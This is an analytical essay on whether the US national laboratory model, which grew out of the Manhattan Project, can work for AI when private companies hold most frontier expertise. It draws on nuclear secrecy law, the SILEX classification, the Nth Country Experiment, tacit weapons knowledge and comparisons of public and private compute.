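# Private ownership of AI expertise and the national laboratory analogy

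## The national laboratory model and the argument from private ownership

The national laboratory analogy holds that a government should deal with AI roughly as the United States dealt with nuclear physics, by funding permanent public research institutions that work at the front of the field. The main objection is that private companies own most of what it takes to build the leading AI models, whereas the nuclear laboratories, on the usual account, grew up inside a state that controlled nearly all knowledge of how to make a bomb. Whether that difference ruins the analogy depends partly on what the laboratories actually were and partly on what people want from an AI equivalent.

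### What a national laboratory is

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories. The system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The federal government asked the University of California to run its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories explains in *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* that the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the university provided the employees and managers. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories still use this model, known as government-owned, contractor-operated.

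Hiring was one reason for using contractors. W. Kenneth Davis directed reactor development in the 1950s at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's sites in 1947. In *GOCO History in DOE*, he doubted that even in wartime the project could have recruited the managers, scientists and engineers it needed if they had had to become government employees. Both companies and universities ran sites. General Electric ran Hanford, where reactors made plutonium, and Monsanto ran the research at Oak Ridge. The commission soon added Brookhaven, on Long Island, at the request of Columbia, Harvard, MIT and several other universities, and the laboratory was working a year after the universities first met about it. Davis credits the physicist Norman Ramsey with the word "national", which Ramsey thought would sound better to the scientists Brookhaven hoped to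 attract.

A national laboratory can change contractors and keep operating. The University of California declined to keep running Sandia in 1948, so Western Electric, a maker of telephone equipment, took it over. Lockheed Martin followed in 1993 and a Honeywell subsidiary in 2017. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* puts the average management fee below 3.5 percent of a laboratory's annual operating costs. The contractor is a hired manager that uses buildings and machines owned by the government.

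Most of the laboratories are also, in law, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government funds these research bodies, outside organisations run them, and they may take only limited kinds of other work. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 in February 2026, 16 of them under the Department of Energy. In the 2024 fiscal year they did over $31 billion of federally funded research, 17 percent of the national total, up from 5 percent in 1953. Under the section of the federal procurement code that governs them, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an agency may use a centre only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data. In return, it must stay free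 of conflicts of interest, and the government does not intend it to use that access to compete with private firms. Gallo adds that the sponsoring agency must have enough expertise of its own to review the centre's performance.

These rules already provide for a publicly funded body that sees companies' secrets. But an agency that wanted a centre to build leading AI models would first have to show that industry could not meet the need equally well, which would be difficult because industry already builds them.

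The laboratories also differ considerably, and the Department of Energy groups them by the office in charge. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for warheads. Writing after the 1991 Gulf War, Davis described these three as still almost wholly devoted to nuclear weapons and related work, while most of the other original laboratories had changed character completely as the Atomic Energy Commission took up civilian uses of the atom. Ten laboratories now come under the Office of Science, which does most of the department's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology. Congress gave the department's science programmes $8.24 billion for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024).

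"A national laboratory for AI" can mean two different things. A weapons laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and US law makes information about their design secret from the moment it exists. A science laboratory builds instruments that no university could afford and lets outside researchers use them. People who invoke the model do not always say which kind they mean.

### What the companies own

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Some writers reserve the term for dangerous models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, adopts a definition that covers only models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The broader sense is more useful here because a state may want the best models for reasons unrelated to danger. The private firms that develop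 these models often call themselves labs, but below, "laboratory" always means a public institution and "AI companies" means the firms.

Training and running a frontier model both require compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training, so most of the leading companies guard their weights closely, though some firms publish theirs as open-weight models.

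Model weights are files, so they can be transferred more easily than tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and only partly write down. An example is an engineer's sense of why a training run is going wrong. Obtaining a company's weights would give a government the company's current model, but not the people who know how to make the next one.

### How the analogy entered AI policy

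In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest use of the nuclear precedent. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation called for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the top priority rating in defence procurement for the supplies those companies need, but it did not mention a laboratory.

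Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, defended this reading of history to Axios (2025). He said the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry" too. He is right about the contracts, but his comparison leaves out who owned the property. General Electric and Monsanto ran plants that the government had built and continued to own, whereas the commission would pay companies to work on their own premises with their own models.

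A few weeks before the commission reported, the Vanderbilt University law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal had called in *The National Security Case for Public AI* for something closer to the older arrangement. By public AI they mean both utility-style regulation of the AI industry and government ownership and operation of parts of the AI supply chain, including data centres, data and models. They want federal staff who can build systems and judge whether a contractor's offer is any good. They worry about dependence on one supplier, and cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. They also argue that safety research needs public researchers with their own frontier models, and that if a truly dangerous model ever appears, accountable officials in a classified facility should be the first to deal with it.

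By that standard, existing programmes fall short. Sitaraman and Pascal fault the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers access to computing, because it depends on the dominant firms to contribute the computing. They expect FASST, a Department of Energy initiative for which the president had requested $455 million, to rely on private infrastructure too. They cite precedents to answer critics who might say that a government cannot hire or build fast enough to keep up: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet, and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for Covid vaccines. The list does not include the national laboratories. They propose that the government acquire the knowledge essentially through recruitment, and they regard rebuilding its technical staff as worth doing for its own sake.

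President Trump brought the comparison into official policy a year later. His executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and traces the national laboratories back to that project. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale with Apollo. The task is more modest than the comparison suggests. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to set up a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and researchers are to use this platform to train scientific models and automate experiments. The order does not require any laboratory to build the most capable general-purpose model in the world.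 Companies are involved throughout, providing computing, joining research agreements and possibly supplying data.

### What nuclear analogies are for

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The design of public research institutions is not one of the four, so this literature covers treaties and inspectors more than laboratories.

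Hatz reports that authors "consistently" point to differences between AI and nuclear technology, including the dominant role of private industry in AI, compared with early state control of nuclear technology. She does not count how many of the 43 make this point, which seems to be a routine concession. Iskander Rehman makes it in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, writing that the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation", while crucial military advances in AI may now happen beyond the US government's control or even its knowledge.

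Hatz thinks the concession that companies lead AI matters little for most of what these authors are doing. They draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary of deterrence and arms racing, and for examples of mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as a way of locking in US dominance. The history also makes radical proposals respectable, since serious people once made them. None of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely. On her account, direct transfer of a policy does, and copying an institution is a case of direct transfer. The concession could therefore defeat the case for building a Los Alamos for AI, though a writer who only borrows deterrence theory can accept it.

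### Pruet's bargain and Zhang's tenant

Jason Pruet directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), an interview for the laboratory's magazine, he says that five years earlier he had thought of AI as one valuable tool among many. By March 2025 he saw a fundamental change in how scientists work, and he wanted the government to respond by returning to an idea of Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American research during the Second World War and afterwards argued for permanent public support of science.

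In Pruet's paraphrase, Bush held that the government should keep the frontiers of knowledge open to everyone, as it had once kept the frontiers of exploration open. After the war, the leaders of Los Alamos concluded that both security and science would depend on studying energetic particles and nuclear reactions. No university could afford the giant machines this required, and Los Alamos could not do the work without the universities. In practice, Bush's principle became a trade in which the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the machines, such as the one at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and the universities supplied much of the science.

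Pruet thinks government support for big science has eroded since, and that the deal should be renewed for AI. Companies spend billions on computers, he says, while no university has the exascale-class machines (capable of about a billion billion calculations a second) needed for the latest models. Los Alamos can offer some help with its Venado computer, which has 2,500 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. A typical university might have 50 or 100. Researchers at the University of California and the University of Michigan, among others, already have access to the laboratory's machines.

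Yet when Dickman asked how recent progress made him feel, Pruet answered, "Like we're behind." He then asked why we shouldn't let private industry build these engines of discovery and let everyone enjoy the results. He fears that without care this would lead to "a very different country than the one we've been in". Still, he thinks partnership with the companies "is the only possible path", because they are so far ahead and are investing so much. He thinks the government must preserve Bush's pact within that partnership, but he does not explain how.

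Bush's pact is hard to apply to AI because, as Pruet tells it, the pact was mostly about equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission had something to trade because nobody else was going to build a giant accelerator for university physicists. AI companies have already built the giant computers, and they decide who may use them. Pruet also says a country can't have "somebody else control your AI". He was talking about rival nations, but the remark applies almost as well to a government and its suppliers. The most promising opening he mentions is for scientists who study models, whoever built them. He says no one can predict what a tenfold increase in compute will do, and his colleague Juston Moore has argued that the first nation to understand AI models scientifically would gain a great strategic advantage.

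Zhang Zhipeng does not share these hopes for partnership. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article for the *South China Morning Post*, Zhang (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project was above all an exercise of state sovereignty. Private contractors such as Chrysler and DuPont took part, but Washington seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. He argues that the Genesis Mission reverses this relationship, because America has "devolved from a sovereign owner to a mere tenant" and lines up like any other customer for technology it neither owns nor understands.

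Some of Zhang's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Davis recounts that contractors, rather than the government, employed most of the staff at the wartime laboratories. Zhang also reads Section 3 of the order as an instruction to secure access to proprietary data, as though the Energy Secretary had to ask for it. The text requires the platform to provide "secure access" to several kinds of data, which is a requirement about safe handling. The intellectual property clause he quotes covers inventions made under the mission, and any joint research programme would need such a clause. He is right that the phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times, so the order came with no guaranteed money. He is also right that the secretary must look for computing among industry partners. But the government does own the federal scientific data, which the order describes as the largest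 such collection in the world.

Zhang and Kuiken interpret the same contracts differently. Kuiken takes them as evidence that the United States has always done this kind of work through industry. Zhang sees contractors working inside a project whose land, plant and patents the state controlled, and he thinks the state no longer has that control.

### The argument in four premises

Zhang's article and Rehman's essay each contain part of a more general argument against the laboratory model. In full it runs as follows.

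1. The national laboratories could play their role because the state held the decisive knowledge.
2. The decisive knowledge of frontier AI is in private hands.
3. The state cannot obtain that knowledge, or rebuild it, at an acceptable cost and speed.
4. A public laboratory without that knowledge cannot do the work people expect of it.

Therefore the national laboratory model fails for AI.

"Decisive" knowledge here means whatever a well-funded newcomer would still lack after reading everything published: unpublished training methods, model weights, private data, and the tacit skill of people who have trained large models before. Compute is equipment rather than knowledge, but the argument has to include it too, because a laboratory that knew how to train a frontier model could not do so without it.

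The argument holds only if a government can neither obtain the expertise from companies nor rebuild it. A government might obtain the expertise by buying access, hiring a company's staff or compelling disclosure, or rebuild it by training its own model from public research. How much it would be willing to pay depends on the purpose. A sum that looks absurd for a science programme may look small to officials who believe, as the commission did in 2024, that they are in a race with China.

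Whether a national laboratory could do "the work people expect" also depends on what that work is. The commission wanted the United States to reach artificial general intelligence first, and a laboratory several steps behind the companies would plainly fail at that. Under the Genesis order, scientists need good models to apply to physics and biology, no matter who trained them. Sitaraman and Pascal want, among other things, officials who can tell a sound contract proposal from a bad one, and the same laboratory could be adequate for that.

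Only the claim about history distinguishes AI from the bomb. The other three premises would be enough to show that a new AI laboratory was in trouble. But if the nuclear laboratories also depended on know-how that private companies held, then the national laboratory model has already worked once despite private ownership.

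## How far the nuclear state monopolised weapons knowledge

The claim that the American state once held the decisive knowledge of nuclear weapons rests largely on the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission and continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information (Quist 2002, *Security Classification of Information*). The commission also controlled the explosive material in a bomb, the patents on weapons inventions and the people who could work on weapons. Broadly, the state later lost control of one of these four and kept the others.

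### Information, material, patents and people

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but Restricted Data has no such limit. In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the government could hypothetically claim a napkin on which a private citizen had scribbled their own bomb design. Under the 1946 act, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States risked life imprisonment, or death if a jury recommended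 it.

According to Wikipedia's article on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an early version of the bill had a section titled "Dissemination of Information" that called for releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality". By the time the bill reached Truman, a section titled "Control of Information" had replaced it.

Physicists, rather than the state, first sought to keep nuclear research secret. In 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, a group reportedly led by the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that might help Germany. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, quotes Quist's account of what was probably the most important of these papers. It showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements,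 got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. However, journals had already published the basic science of fission, so no later law could make it secret again.

Because the government controlled fissile material, even someone who knew every secret at Los Alamos would have lacked the material for a bomb. Fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235, sustains the bomb's chain reaction. Congress made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States, whoever had produced it, and promised to compensate any previous owner. The commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could lend fissile material to researchers, and Congress wanted it to do so widely, but no borrower could have enough for a weapon.

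Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and compensated the existing holders. An inventor could still patent something with other uses, such as a new pump, but could not enforce the patent against anyone who used the pump to enrich uranium. Inventors also had to describe any relevant discovery to the commission, usually within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. A company that improved a process therefore could not hide the improvement from the government or charge others to use it, but it could apply for an award.

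Finally, the state controlled who had access to weapons knowledge. Before a contractor could let an employee see Restricted Data, the FBI had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the commission had to decide that access was safe. Congress also made it a crime to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the commission's authorisation, though it explicitly left private research on weapons legal. But a private weapons designer would have had no plutonium, no patent to sell and hardly anyone he could lawfully tell about his work. In practice, the commission, acting through its contractors, was the only employer with a use for weapons designers. A physicist could leave to teach, but he could not take his designs to a competitor.

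### What the contractors could keep

DuPont designed and built the plutonium reactors at Hanford and ran them until General Electric took over in 1946. Union Carbide ran the plant at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which separates the isotopes by pushing uranium gas through porous barriers. AT&T managed Sandia from 1949 through its subsidiary Western Electric. The government hired these companies because they knew how to design chemical works and organise mass production, and the government had no comparable organisation. The companies held a great deal of knowledge in the sense that they employed people who could do the work.

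The contractors' legal position was much weaker. Congress had the president transfer to the commission whatever rights the government held in the wartime processes, technical information, patents and inventions. After 1946, companies that produced fissile material did so in plants the commission owned. Their contracts had to allow frequent inspections and require any reports the commission wanted, and they needed permission to subcontract any of the work. The commission therefore had the right to inspect everything its contractors did, and it could check its findings in its own research facilities.

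A contractor could collect its fee, use its general engineering experience elsewhere, and enforce its patents against people in unrelated businesses. It could not sell enriched uranium, help anyone produce it abroad, or build an ordinary nuclear power station. The commission could license civilian uses of atomic energy, but with narrow exceptions it could not license activities that produced fissile material, even as a by-product, and ordinary power reactors produce plutonium.

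These terms largely support Zhang's picture of the state as sovereign owner, except that the state could not own what the engineers had learned. A DuPont engineer who went back to nylon after Hanford still knew how to run a remote-controlled chemical plant. The law restricted what he could disclose and build, but DuPont could use his skill for anything except the purpose for which he had acquired it.

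### Private companies inside the secret

Congress loosened the arrangement with a second Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Private companies could now own and operate reactors under licence, and they could apply for permits to see the Restricted Data needed for civilian work. The statute's definition of Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page still uses, remained as broad as before and now explicitly mentioned weapon design. The opening findings of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* refer to "permitting the property of the United States to be used" because the government still owned the reactor fuel. Congress did not allow private ownership of fuel until 1964.

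As well as reactor data, the Atomic Energy Commission's permits covered data on isotope separation, the enrichment of uranium. Enrichment is the step that most directly connects a power programme to a bomb, yet even here the state's policy was to give selected companies access on condition that they kept the data secret.

In the SILEX case, the government applied the same power to knowledge it had never possessed. SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed it, and an American enrichment company, USEC, acquired it. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared parts of the process to be Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) describes the information as "privately generated". In 1998, after criticism from public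 interest groups, the department had adopted a rule that only the secretary or the deputy secretary could classify privately generated information, in writing and with public notice. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

Secrecy News later called SILEX a unique case, then printed a correction. A Department of Energy official remembered at least one similar decision, about another laser method of separating isotopes. A former official recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated some laser fusion technology from KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had published a notice asking "any person" working on isotope separation to tell it about any process shown to work, so that it could advise on classification. The government evidently used its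 power over private inventions more than once, though it seems to have done so rarely.

Classification did not stop SILEX from becoming a business. According to the company's own account, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, the Australian and American governments signed a cooperation agreement in 2000 to prepare SILEX for commercial use in the United States. In 2016 Global Laser Enrichment, which holds the American project, agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride, left over from decades of government enrichment, as feedstock. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian safety regulator, had licensed a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, as FAS reported at the time, but General Electric-Hitachi never built it. At the end of November 2026 the NRC licensed another plant in Paducah, Kentucky, which World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence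 for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) describes as the first of its kind.

The skill behind SILEX belonged to a private foreign company from the beginning. The government decided who could learn about the process and whether anyone could build a plant with it. It never needed to own the technology or understand it better than its inventors did. This kind of control costs much less than running a laboratory, but it is weaker because silencing an inventor doesn't give the government the inventor's skill.

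Nobody knows whether the law would have survived a court challenge from an owner of private information. Aftergood noted that no court had ruled on whether the government may constitutionally classify private information in this way. The closest test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The government won a preliminary injunction, but the case collapsed because someone else published the information before an appeal court could rule.

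### A bomb design from the library

Much of the theory of the bomb had been becoming public since 1945, partly through the government's own publications. That year it released the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project that explained in general terms the simpler of the two bomb designs, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. The report omitted the other design, implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount this history in a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They write that the lawsuit against *The Progressive* backfired by confirming some of Morland's guesses. It also made collecting bomb information a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a technical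 report on nuclear weapons development, which had been declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

By then the government had privately tested how far a newcomer could get in designing a nuclear bomb from open sources. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, gave that task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily any additional country could join the nuclear powers. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

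The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified records, has published what the government will release about the experiment. The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use the laboratory's unclassified computing support but had to avoid secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case a facial expression gave away an answer. They also needed security clearances. Although everything they read was public, any weapon design they produced became Restricted Data as they wrote it down.

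Dobson and Selden chose implosion, partly because it was harder and therefore more interesting. After about three person-years of work they had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build the device. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test". James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

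That recollection, which journalists published decades later, is weak evidence. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubted the whole result in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012). The official summary has so many deletions that readers cannot tell how well the design would have performed. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed it reported that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and thought the designers' confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success, and his hunch was that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

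Documents released since then weaken Wellerstein's conclusion somewhat. In an announcement at the time, the State Department credited the physicists with "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank told audiences that the experiment's success was one of only two unclassified facts about it. So officials in 1967 believed it had worked. The calculations behind their belief remain secret, and Wellerstein's point about the yield stands. "Credible" seems a fair word for the design if it means that a government would have had to take it seriously.

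Two other limits matter at least as much. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore was selective and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The three also worked only on paper. An appendix to the report assumed a 200-megawatt reactor to make the plutonium, as well as processing plants, at a typical cost of $60 million, plus perhaps $10 million a year to run them and several hundred staff. Building and running these facilities was most of the difficulty of getting a bomb. Dobson and Selden thought their fission bomb needed no explosive test, but they could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

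### Skill that comes only from practice

MacKenzie and Spinardi tested the common belief that nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They asked what tacit knowledge a country would still lack if it had all the documents. They interviewed nearly 50 current and retired designers and computing specialists from the weapons laboratories, discussing only unclassified matters and asking about the design process rather than the features of any weapon. They compared the interviews with the history of wartime Los Alamos and with what historians know of other countries' programmes.

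Even excellent physicists could badly underestimate the task. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. In 1943 a physicist explained the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Most of the remaining work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off every part of the explosive shell at almost exactly the same moment.

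By the late 1980s weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but did not fully trust them. One said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. For the rest they relied on judgment, which they learned by working beside older designers and comparing their own predictions with test results. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the trade properly. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the country at the time ranged from about 50 to about 70.

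Production also relied on judgment. If a part arrived scratched, the factory often had to ask a designer whether the scratch mattered. Livermore handled some 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. For one warhead, technicians had to judge by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond, because no instrument did it as well.

Foreign programmes provide a rough check on what the designers claimed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team decided that copying it would be safest. They still needed four years, slightly more than the Manhattan Project had taken, and had to repeat most of its calculations and experiments. The British had sent more than 20 people to Los Alamos during the war, including Fuchs. After the 1946 Act ended that collaboration, the British tried to rebuild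 the American bomb from memory, which took five years. Their explosive lenses, the shaped blocks that focus the blast inwards, kept shrinking unevenly in the moulds, and the team eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still spent several years mastering implosion.

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge decays if nobody uses it. If every country stopped designing and making weapons for about two generations, they argue, a later government would have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had the old drawings. Their best evidence comes from the three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. Some senior people left the laboratories, and those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs. One interviewee said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, they discovered that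 they had severely underestimated the effect of ageing on some weapons. The United States stopped testing again in the early 1990s. About a decade later, Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for warheads, told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus.

Three years without tests made designers overconfident, but this does not show that they forgot how to design a bomb. The claim about two generations is a prediction, and the paper treats it cautiously. It notes that many weapons designers opposed a test ban and so had a reason to stress the value of experience, although neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied that experience was valuable. Most interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for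 error, and a cruder bomb might need less judgment. The length of the foreign programmes does not measure the difficulty of design alone, because each country had to produce its fissile material at the same time.

The study is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment, in which Dobson and Selden showed that good physicists could reach a plausible design by reading. The Soviet and British teams had far better information than any library held, but still had to learn how to make the parts. Frank himself told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

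### The right to put the skills together

The state never monopolised most of the individual skills that went into a bomb. The British physicist who suggested explosive lenses at Los Alamos had previously worked on armour-piercing charges, and mining companies and makers of industrial diamonds also use shaped explosions. Reactor engineers in the power industry learned how neutrons behave in fissile material and how to handle and machine it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a new weapons programme might recruit experienced people from both fields. Private companies also kept some of the expertise, including the contractors' engineers and Silex Systems' laser enrichment technology.

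The American state monopolised the right to combine these skills and use the result. Only the commission could own enough fissile material for a weapon, and only people working with its authorisation could build and test one. The monopoly applied only within the United States, where it held up well even after much of the information had leaked, because it rested more on material and law than on secrecy.

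Only the state could lawfully test a bomb, which gave it one skill that nobody else in the country could acquire, the judgment designers gained from testing. A few dozen people in two laboratories had this judgment, and it was decisive knowledge in the sense the argument requires.

So the first premise is true in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Los Alamos began without decisive knowledge, because in 1943 nobody had designed a working bomb. The government brought together skills that universities, companies and the armed forces already had, and the laboratory learned the rest by doing work that was illegal for everyone else. A public AI laboratory would have no such legal monopoly, because any company that can afford to train a frontier model may lawfully do so, and it would face several companies that already have years of practice.

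## What AI companies hold that governments do not

Those years of practice have given the companies model weights, training methods, compute, data, internal test results, and models that nobody outside has used. The argument's second premise, that the decisive knowledge of frontier AI is in private hands, does not distinguish among these assets. A government could rent or copy some of them, some lose much of their value within a year, and others never leave the company.

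### How companies overtook the universities

Companies took the lead in AI fairly recently, from universities rather than the state. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the next year, and one of the three, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. In 2017 a small group at Google published the transformer design. Pruet explained to Dickman that it made it possible to build much larger models, which turned out to perform better.

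Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts notable AI models using a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for reasons such as record results or heavy citation, so the list does not cover every model, but a different selection would be unlikely to reverse a ratio of 87 to one. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while the two leading universities, Stanford and Tsinghua in Beijing, produced 26 each.

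No government laboratory is among the 20 most productive organisations of those years. A few companies gathered AI skills in the 2010s, largely because they could pay for the computers, whereas in the 1940s the American government had brought scattered skills together in its own laboratories.

### Compute

The largest AI data centre by power capacity in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its data centre figures on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

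Some chips do more computing per watt than others, so Epoch AI also counts H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one as the peak performance of a single H100, an Nvidia GPU. On this measure, New Carlisle is smaller than Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Abilene grew from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November. If each of the 2,500 GPUs in Los Alamos's Venado counts as one H100, that increase was about 100 times Venado's GPU capacity.

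The biggest public machines are larger than Venado but still far behind those of AI companies. El Capitan, at Livermore, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two more machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply that one Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

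| Machine | Main user | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | Operating |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | Operating |
| Solstice, Argonne | Department of Energy | about 250,000 | Planned |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Department of Energy | about 44,000 | Operating |
| Equinox, Argonne | Department of Energy | about 25,000 | Due in 2026 |
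| Venado, Los Alamos | Department of Energy | about 2,500 | Operating |

The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers hides the gap in computing power between AI companies and governments, because most private AI clusters never enter it. It scores machines on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulation needs. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that a public machine in Shenzhen came first in November, followed by El Capitan and then machines at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. Only 27 new systems joined that list, the fewest in its 33 years, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the drop to AI data centres taking up new hardware. A Chinese news report, 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies controlled about 71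 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

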